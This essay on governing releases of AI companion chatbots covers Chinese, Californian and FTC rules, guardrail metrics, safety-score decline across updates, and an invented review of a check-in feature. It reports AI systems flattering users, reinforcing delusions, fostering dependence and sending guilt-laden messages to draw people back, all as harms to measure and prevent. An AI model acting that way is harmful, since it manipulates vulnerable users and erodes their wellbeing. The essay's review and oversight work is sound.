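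- **Leaving.** Providers may not keep a conversation going to stop someone from logging out, which rules out the farewell tactics in companion apps.
- **Crises.** When a user's life is clearly at risk, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The ban on making dependence a goal comes closest to regulating engagement targets. A target of 5 percent more daily users would probably not break it, because new users can raise that number without anyone becoming dependent. A regulator would need stronger evidence, such as a plan to make lonely users come back more often. The warnings may also do little for users who know their companion is software and are attached to it anyway.

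China also restricts flattery, but translations of the rule differ. City-Yuwa describes a ban on catering to users so excessively that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), carried in English on a Chinese government website, joins these parts with "or", so excessive catering alone would be banned. A regulator would need evidence that a user's relationships had suffered under the first reading, while transcripts of a very flattering chatbot might be enough under the second. A company should have lawyers check the Chinese text and should plan for the stricter reading until regulators clarify the rule.

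Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop the service.

Companies began changing their products in response to the rules before the rules took effect. The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customisable personas in their chatbots, that Tencent had already removed a similar feature, and that NetEase's companion app Miaoshi would close. The rules require providers to give advance notice, if possible, when they close a whole service.

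### The FTC's questions as a review checklist

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required much of the information that a launch review should record. It set no safety standard, but it required a company official to swear to the answers.

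| What the FTC demanded | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and any link between use and revenue | Team targets, product plans and presentations to investors |
| Median, 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent, by age group | Usage figures that show the heaviest users separately |
| How the product uses memories, chat history and system prompts | Logs of what the model read, and the design documents |
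| Safeguards that the company considered or tested but rejected, with reasons | Minutes of the review, including objections |
| The metrics and thresholds for each version | Pass marks that the team wrote before testing |
| The job title and expertise of whoever approved each version | A signed launch decision |
| Harms found after release, and how the company found them | Complaints, detector results and incident reports |

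The percentiles are especially useful. Suppose an update leaves the median user at 10 minutes a day but raises the 95th percentile from two hours to four. A chart of the median would show no change, even though at least one user in twenty would now spend four hours or more a day with the chatbot.

The demand to disclose rejected safeguards is harder to answer after the fact. If a team considers turning off memory for users in crisis and decides against it, the team should record why at the time. A product manager who reconstructs the decision two years later may remember only the reasons that look good.

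The FTC appears to have published no report from this study by December 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that such studies often take years. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The investigation concerns the risks to consumers from increasingly autonomous AI, and the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

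### Would these rules have stopped HH?

These laws would probably not stop a company from releasing an update like HH, OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, in December 2026. In California, the company would meet the main condition for letting users talk to it by having a working suicide-prevention protocol. To ban it, EU regulators would have to show that its flattery was a manipulative technique likely to cause significant harm. The manipulation assessment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is mainly about large-scale influence, and might not cover a chatbot that told one person to trust their delusions.

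China's ban on excessive catering to users fits best. But an update that changes the model's tone adds no obvious feature and may use no new technology, so the company could decide that it needs no new assessment. The ban would still apply after release, when people were already using the model.

General consumer law can also apply to a sycophantic chatbot after it has caused harm. Elbadil's *تحقيق فيدرالي يستهدف أنتروبك وأوبن إيه آي بسبب مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, says that eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that its product reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. If the states win, companies will have a strong reason to test for both, but the case will not set a pass mark for reviewers to apply to the next update.

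The launch record should therefore list legal approval separately from the answers on engagement and sycophancy. A lawyer can confirm that the crisis protocol exists and the reminders work, but someone else still has to show that the update isn't more flattering than the last one.

### Are the rules too vague, or too heavy for small developers?

Lawyers and scholars have criticised the definitions in both countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that SB 243 as drafted could cover a bank's motivational savings coach or a "study buddy" on a learning platform. The final text exempts bots used *only* for certain business purposes, so a savings coach that also chats about a user's divorce could still be covered. Covering it may be sensible, since the user can become attached to the coach whatever the bank calls it, but a small bank may not realise that the law applies.

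In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that China's rules define key concepts poorly and leave it unclear which companies are responsible. They also say the rules classify vulnerable people by too few criteria, and propose considering users' mental state. The special protections are mostly for minors and older people, so a 35-year-old recovering from psychosis gets only the general protections.

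More precise rules have weaknesses too. China's two-hour reminder is easy to check, but a short break might restart the clock, depending on how the company defines continuous use. A vague ban on excessive catering at least covers tactics nobody has thought of yet. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable conversations.

The other objection is the burden of compliance. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) warns that the Chinese draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in the United States and predicts a patchwork of laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think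 tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

A company could probably satisfy the timing rules in California, New York and China by reminding all users every two hours that they are talking to an AI and might want a break. Other duties are harder to combine. China requires providers to contact someone when a user's life is at risk, but doing this elsewhere without consent could break privacy law.

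SB 243 has no exemption for small companies. An injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 500 users each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $500,000, which could close a start-up. The EU, by contrast, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two limits.

Making the checks cheaper for small developers would be better than exempting them altogether, because even a small app will have users in crisis. China's rules encourage providers to test their services on shared sandbox platforms. Regulators elsewhere could fund a set of clinician-written crisis conversations that a five-person company could use to test its product before launch.

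## When should the answers delay, limit or stop a release?

Suppose a company's assistant has 2 million weekly users and already remembers personal conversations. The product team wants it to send a check-in message when a user has been quiet for three days. It might ask how a job interview went, or whether the user has made up with their sister. Many people would like this, but others might come back only because the message made them feel guilty. Anyone holding the user's phone could also read the message on the lock screen.

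The company and its results are invented, but its reviewers face a common problem. They will bring both good and bad results to the launch meeting. If they wait until then to decide how much each result matters, the people who want to launch can explain away the bad ones.

### Setting limits before the test

Spotify has a written rule for such decisions. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the company sorts its metrics into four types:

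- **Success metrics** should improve.
- **Guardrail metrics** may get worse, but only by less than a margin that the team sets beforehand.
- **Deterioration metrics** should not get worse at all. Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.
- **Quality metrics** show whether the experiment itself worked, for example whether the two groups had the intended sizes.

A success metric for the check-ins could be the share of people who say several days later that the message was useful. A guardrail could be the share who say they spent longer with the assistant than they wanted, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

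In a guardrail test, the team assumes that the harm exceeds the margin until it has strong evidence that it doesn't, whereas in an ordinary test it assumes that nothing has changed until it has strong evidence of harm. Suppose 2,000 people in each group answer the survey, and the share who regret the time is 12 percent without check-ins and 13 percent with them. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 3. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the check-ins would fail the guardrail test because a rise of 3 points is still possible.

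With 10,000 answers per group and the same percentages, the range would narrow to between 0.1 and 1.9 points. The guardrail test would pass, and the deterioration test would detect a small increase in regret. The reviewers would then know that check-ins do some harm, but less than the limit they chose.

If an update must pass every guardrail, the team can test each one at the usual significance level, as Schultzberg and colleagues show. But harmless updates will fail more often unless the team runs larger tests. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80 percent chance of clearing a harmless update, about 33 percent of harmless updates will clear all five. To raise that to 80 percent, each guardrail needs about a 96 percent chance of clearing a harmless update.

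The team also has to decide whom to count. Suppose only a fifth of users go quiet, and check-ins raise regret among them by 5 points. Across all users the rise is 1 point, which is within the margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes a similar problem in medicine. If 10 percent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The team should therefore survey only the users in both groups who have gone quiet, counting from their first quiet spell. Nobody has received a check-in before then, so the groups are still comparable.

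### Who decides, and what an override needs

The company names its head of safety as the decider, because she has no target for return visits. The chief executive can overrule her, but only in writing and before the launch. The written reason has to state:

- which limit the release missed, and by how much
- why the benefit justifies the extra harm, and who will bear it
- who objected
- what result would reverse the decision
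- when the override expires

Without an expiry date, an exception easily becomes the new standard, because the next team can point to it.

Sometimes a limit turns out to be wrong. Clinicians may find, for example, that an automated judge has been marking good replies as failures. The company should still treat any change to the limit after the results arrive as an override, so that someone has to sign and explain it.

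The company also needs a procedure for cases where experts object to a release with good metrics, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025 before the company overruled them. It can settle most of these disputes within about a week:

1. The person who objects collects about ten examples and describes the problem in a sentence.
2. A data scientist from another team says which metric would have changed if the objection were right.
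3. If that metric exists and the test was large enough, the decider can rely on it.
4. If no such metric exists, the team has five working days to build a rough test.
5. If it can't build one in time, the decider reads the examples and chooses between a small release and none.

The time limits keep one uneasy tester from holding up a launch indefinitely. They also keep the product team from dismissing an objection because it didn't include numbers.

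### How small losses add up

Many teams require only that a new version be no worse than the current one. This rule is easy to apply and catches large drops, but each release becomes the standard for the next. Suppose 98 percent of the assistant's replies in simulated crises are safe, and the company allows a drop of one point per update. After ten updates that all passed, the figure could be 88 percent, and unsafe replies would be six times as common.

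Even a rule that allows no drop can let small ones through, because they are hard to detect. With 500 separate test replies per version, a fall from 98 to 97 percent would be statistically significant only about one time in six.

Medical researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. If a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the standard, the next one can be slightly worse again. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated the risk for 174 such trials by simulating which treatments would pass if 69 percent of new ones were really worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. The result depends heavily on the assumed 69 percent.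 When they assumed 50 percent instead, the average chance was 36 percent.

Such chains can get long under US medical device law. Under a route called 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestry of 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. Almost all of the 400 earlier devices in the chains descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe. Of the 74 new meshes with a known ancestor, 12 descended from products that manufacturers had recalled over flaws in design or materials. The paper does not show that these 12 inherited the flaws, but the equivalence rule did not require anyone to check.

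The products in a chain can also become quite different from each other. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes how the FDA cleared a test for a tumour's origin because it resembled software for diagnosing autoimmune disease. The FDA had cleared that software because it resembled a kit for detecting illegal drugs.

AI companies publish too little to show how common this decline is in chatbots, but OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant shows what it could look like. The card compares four successive versions of OpenAI's faster chat model by the share of replies that met the company's policy.

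| Test | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| Emotional reliance, in simulated conversations | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |

On sexual content involving minors, the score fell with every version, and the failure rate rose from 7.6 to 19 percent. But OpenAI reported statistical significance only against the previous version, and the last drop was not significant. A reviewer who looked only at that comparison would have seen no clear problem.

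These scores again come from deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI tested the models without the app's other safeguards, which include extra protections for users it believes are under 18. OpenAI also doesn't say how many prompts it used, so outsiders can't calculate whether the whole decline could be due to chance. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier card gave "vanishingly little detail" about these tests. But GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on self-harm, and the self-harm scores of OpenAI's slower "thinking" models rose over three versions, from 92.6 to 98.7 percent, before slipping to 95.9.

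The choice of baseline can make a decline look like an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of its predecessor, but better than the August version. Although OpenAI disclosed both comparisons, a team that wanted to launch could have shown its reviewers only the comparison with the August version, which had failed about half the time in OpenAI's test of emotional reliance.

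An absolute limit, such as "at least 97 percent of crisis replies must be safe", stops a long decline. But it would let a model fall from 99.5 to 97.1 percent in one update, and it loses its meaning if the team changes the prompts or the judge. The company with the check-ins therefore uses three limits for crisis replies:

- at least 97 percent must be safe
- the score may fall by no more than 1 point from the current version
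- it may fall by no more than 2 points from a fixed reference version, which engineers test again each time with the same prompts and judge

The reference version is the last one that passed a full review, and only a version that passes another full review can replace it. Google already does something similar for dangerous capabilities, comparing new versions with the last one that had a full assessment. In medicine, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo.

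### The review of the check-ins

The company tests the check-ins on adult volunteers and in simulated conversations. Among people who go quiet, the share who return within a week rises from 40 to 46 percent, and 71 percent of those surveyed call the message useful. The product team asks to launch. The other results, also invented for this example, are mixed.

| Question | Limit set before the test | Invented result | Outcome |
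|---|---|---|---|
| **Metrics:** do people regret the extra time? | Rule out a rise of more than 2 points | Up from 12% to 13%, but a rise of 3 points is possible | Unclear |
| **Persuasion:** do check-ins use guilt, urgency or teasing hints? | At most 10 in 1,000 | 64 in 1,000 | Fail |
| **Memory:** do they raise private matters the user did not ask to revisit? | None in 300 sensitive test histories | 21 in 300 | Fail |
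| **Crisis:** is the assistant safe when someone in crisis replies? | The three limits above | 98% safe, against 98% for the current version and 98.5% for the reference | Pass |
| **Crisis:** how long do flagged conversations wait on a busy night? | 30 minutes | 70 minutes at full scale | Fail |
| **Age:** what share of minors would receive check-ins? | At most 1% | 8% with age prediction, 0.5% with age verification | Pass only with verification |

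The persuasion result makes the rise in returns less impressive. The engineers tried several message styles and kept the one that got the most replies. It included lines such as "I had a thought about you and your sister", which resemble the curiosity tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found so effective when users say goodbye. The team can't tell how much of the 6-point rise came from these lines until it repeats the trial without them.

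A clinician then raises a problem that none of the metrics covers. A user recovering from mania may have stopped messaging because they are finally sleeping at night, so a message that brings them back could do harm. The A/B test would count their return as a success. In four days, the team writes 120 histories in which users say they want to sleep more or use the assistant less. The assistant sends an unprompted message in 83 of them.

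The head of safety delays the launch for three weeks. She doesn't refuse the feature altogether, because many people found the messages useful and engineers can fix the faults. She also rejects an immediate small release, since a manipulative message or an exposed secret harms the person who receives it, however few others do. Her decision lists five changes, each with an owner:

- Users turn check-ins on themselves and choose the subject and day, such as "ask me on Friday how the interview went".
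- The assistant sends one message and does not write again if the user doesn't answer.
- The wording comes from a fixed set that clinicians have approved, and the lock screen shows only that a message has arrived.
- The assistant sends nothing to people who have said they want to use it less.
- Only adults who have verified their age can turn the feature on.

The product team objects because these changes will probably remove much of the rise in return visits. The head of safety replies that a feature should not get credit for bringing people back if it has to use guilt to do so.

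The engineers have seen the original test cases, so the retest uses new ones. Of 1,000 messages, 3 use guilt, urgency or teasing hints. None of the 300 sensitive histories produces an unwanted disclosure, and the assistant leaves alone all 120 people who want to use it less. But with zero failures in 300 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 exposed secrets in 100,000 similar cases. Because of this risk and the unanswered question about regret, the head of safety approves a limited release, designed partly to answer that question.

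### Rollout and stop conditions

| Stage | Who gets check-ins | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 volunteers | 2 weeks | No serious incident, and no flagged conversation waits more than 30 minutes |
| 2 | 50,000 volunteers, chosen at random from 100,000 | 8 weeks | The survey rules out a rise in regret of more than 2 points |
| 3 | Any verified adult who asks, up to the number that staff can support | Until the second review | The decider renews the approval |

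In the second stage, the other 50,000 volunteers wait and serve as the comparison group. This is fairer than comparing volunteers with everyone else, because people who want check-ins may already be lonelier or more attached to the assistant. If a fifth of each group answers the survey, the team will get the 10,000 answers it needs from each.

Staff must immediately switch off the feature for everyone if they find a serious problem, such as a reply that gives harmful advice to someone in crisis, a check-in sent to a known minor, or a message that contains another user's memories. If they find a less urgent problem, such as long waits on two nights in a week or more than 10 manipulative messages in a sample of 1,000, the company must stop adding users until staff have fixed the problem.

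Any engineer or safety reviewer on duty can switch off the check-ins without asking permission, but only the head of safety can turn them back on. After a mistaken shutdown, users miss an evening of messages, but a dangerous fault could run for hours while staff try to reach an executive at 3 a.m.

The team then rehearses the shutdown. The switch stops new check-ins within 4 minutes, but 1,100 messages already in the queue still go out. The engineers change the switch to clear the queue as well, and repeat the rehearsal. They also run the current crisis tests on the assistant without check-ins, because the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 turned out to be sycophantic too. Finally, they write a short notice for people whose check-in won't arrive, since some may be waiting for it.

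### After the release

Monitoring has to continue after launch because a short test contains few severe cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its measurements of sensitive conversations during the GPT-5.1 A/B tests had wide error bars, and kept measuring afterwards. For the check-ins, clinicians read the conversations a detector flags. Each week they also read a random sample from users who have agreed to this, which can reveal failures the detector misses.

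Staff file an incident report within a day. It records the message, the stored notes the model read, the software version, what happened to the user, and how staff responded. User support can file reports too, because a worried relative may contact the company before any detector flags a problem.

A promise to investigate is easy to forget if it has no date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on both self-harm tests. It also scored 10.1 points lower on health questions that tested when to ask for context before an emergency referral. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm replies online, so it released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. In May, OpenAI made the same promise about GPT-5.5 Instant without reporting what it had learned from the first investigation.

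The company with the check-ins sets its second review for 12 weeks after the first volunteer joins. If the head of safety has not renewed the approval by then, the feature switches off. A new underlying model, a younger audience or a fifth update would bring the review forward.

Medical device recalls are some reason for reviewers to count a product's updates. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. The modifications may not have caused the recalls, because manufacturers may change complicated or troubled devices more often, but a product with frequent updates deserves a closer look in either case.

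### Do reviews before release prevent harm?

It is hard to tell from recall figures when to delay, limit or stop a release. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 113 of the most serious device recalls between 2005 and 2009. Manufacturers had brought 71 percent of these devices to market through 510(k), the lighter of the two main review routes. This is not strong evidence for stricter review, because figures in the same article imply that 510(k) handled an even larger share of submissions to the two routes, about 93 percent between 2003 and 2007.

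*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that, within nine years, manufacturers recalled 32 percent of devices that had passed the FDA's stricter review, compared with 12.6 percent of those cleared through 510(k). The FDA reserves the stricter review mainly for the riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive, so the higher recall rate doesn't mean that strict review makes devices dangerous.

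An AI company that compares its own launches will have the same difficulty. Launches that get a full review will probably cause more incidents than those that skip it, because reviewers concentrate on risky products. A fairer method is to take launches that staff consider borderline, randomly select half of them for a full review, and compare how many problems appear later in each group. A large company could do this within a year or two, though severe harms might still be too rare to compare.

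The device studies also cover whole systems of regulation, so they can't show whether a checklist works. Their warning about chains of comparison is more relevant to AI products, since a team that releases monthly updates can build such a chain in a year. Engineers can withdraw software in minutes, while removing a mesh takes surgery. A company can therefore accept more uncertainty about faults that it can detect and reverse quickly. It can't reverse a suicide or the disclosure of a secret, so it needs stronger evidence about those risks before launch.

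### The case against waiting

Delays can hurt users too. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that the model made up to 26.8 percent fewer false statements when it searched the web, according to OpenAI. If OpenAI had blocked the model over its self-harm scores, people would have kept getting more false answers. Reviewers should ask the product team to estimate how much each week of delay would hurt users, and whether part of the update can go out sooner. Three weeks without check-ins about job interviews is a small loss when one message in 16 was manipulative. If the feature also reminded people to take their medicine, the company could release those reminders first.

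Adults may also want a risky product. Someone who lives alone may know that an assistant is software and that they could become attached to it, and still want it to message them on Sundays. Reviewers shouldn't block that just because they wouldn't want it themselves. But a person may turn on check-ins in a good month and receive them during a depression, so the assistant should ask from time to time whether they still want the check-ins and make it easy to stop them. Agreeing to check-ins also doesn't mean agreeing to messages that use guilt or false urgency.

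A product manager who argues that a rival will launch the same feature anyway should have evidence of how many users would switch, because the argument matters only if many would. Suppose the original check-ins would seriously harm 10 in every 10,000 users, and a rival's version would harm 20. If the company launches to 100,000 people, it harms 100 of them. If it waits and 10 percent move to the rival, the rival's version harms 20. Waiting would be worse only if more than half of them switched.

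The objection that checklists become a ritual is harder to answer, because a completed form looks the same whether or not anyone thought about it. Google's launch engineers tried to prevent this by requiring a justification for every question. A company can also test its reviewers, perhaps twice a year, by submitting a deliberately flawed candidate, such as a version trained to flatter. A safeguard should prevent it from reaching users. If the reviewers approve it, the company should find out whether they lacked the right test or ignored its result.
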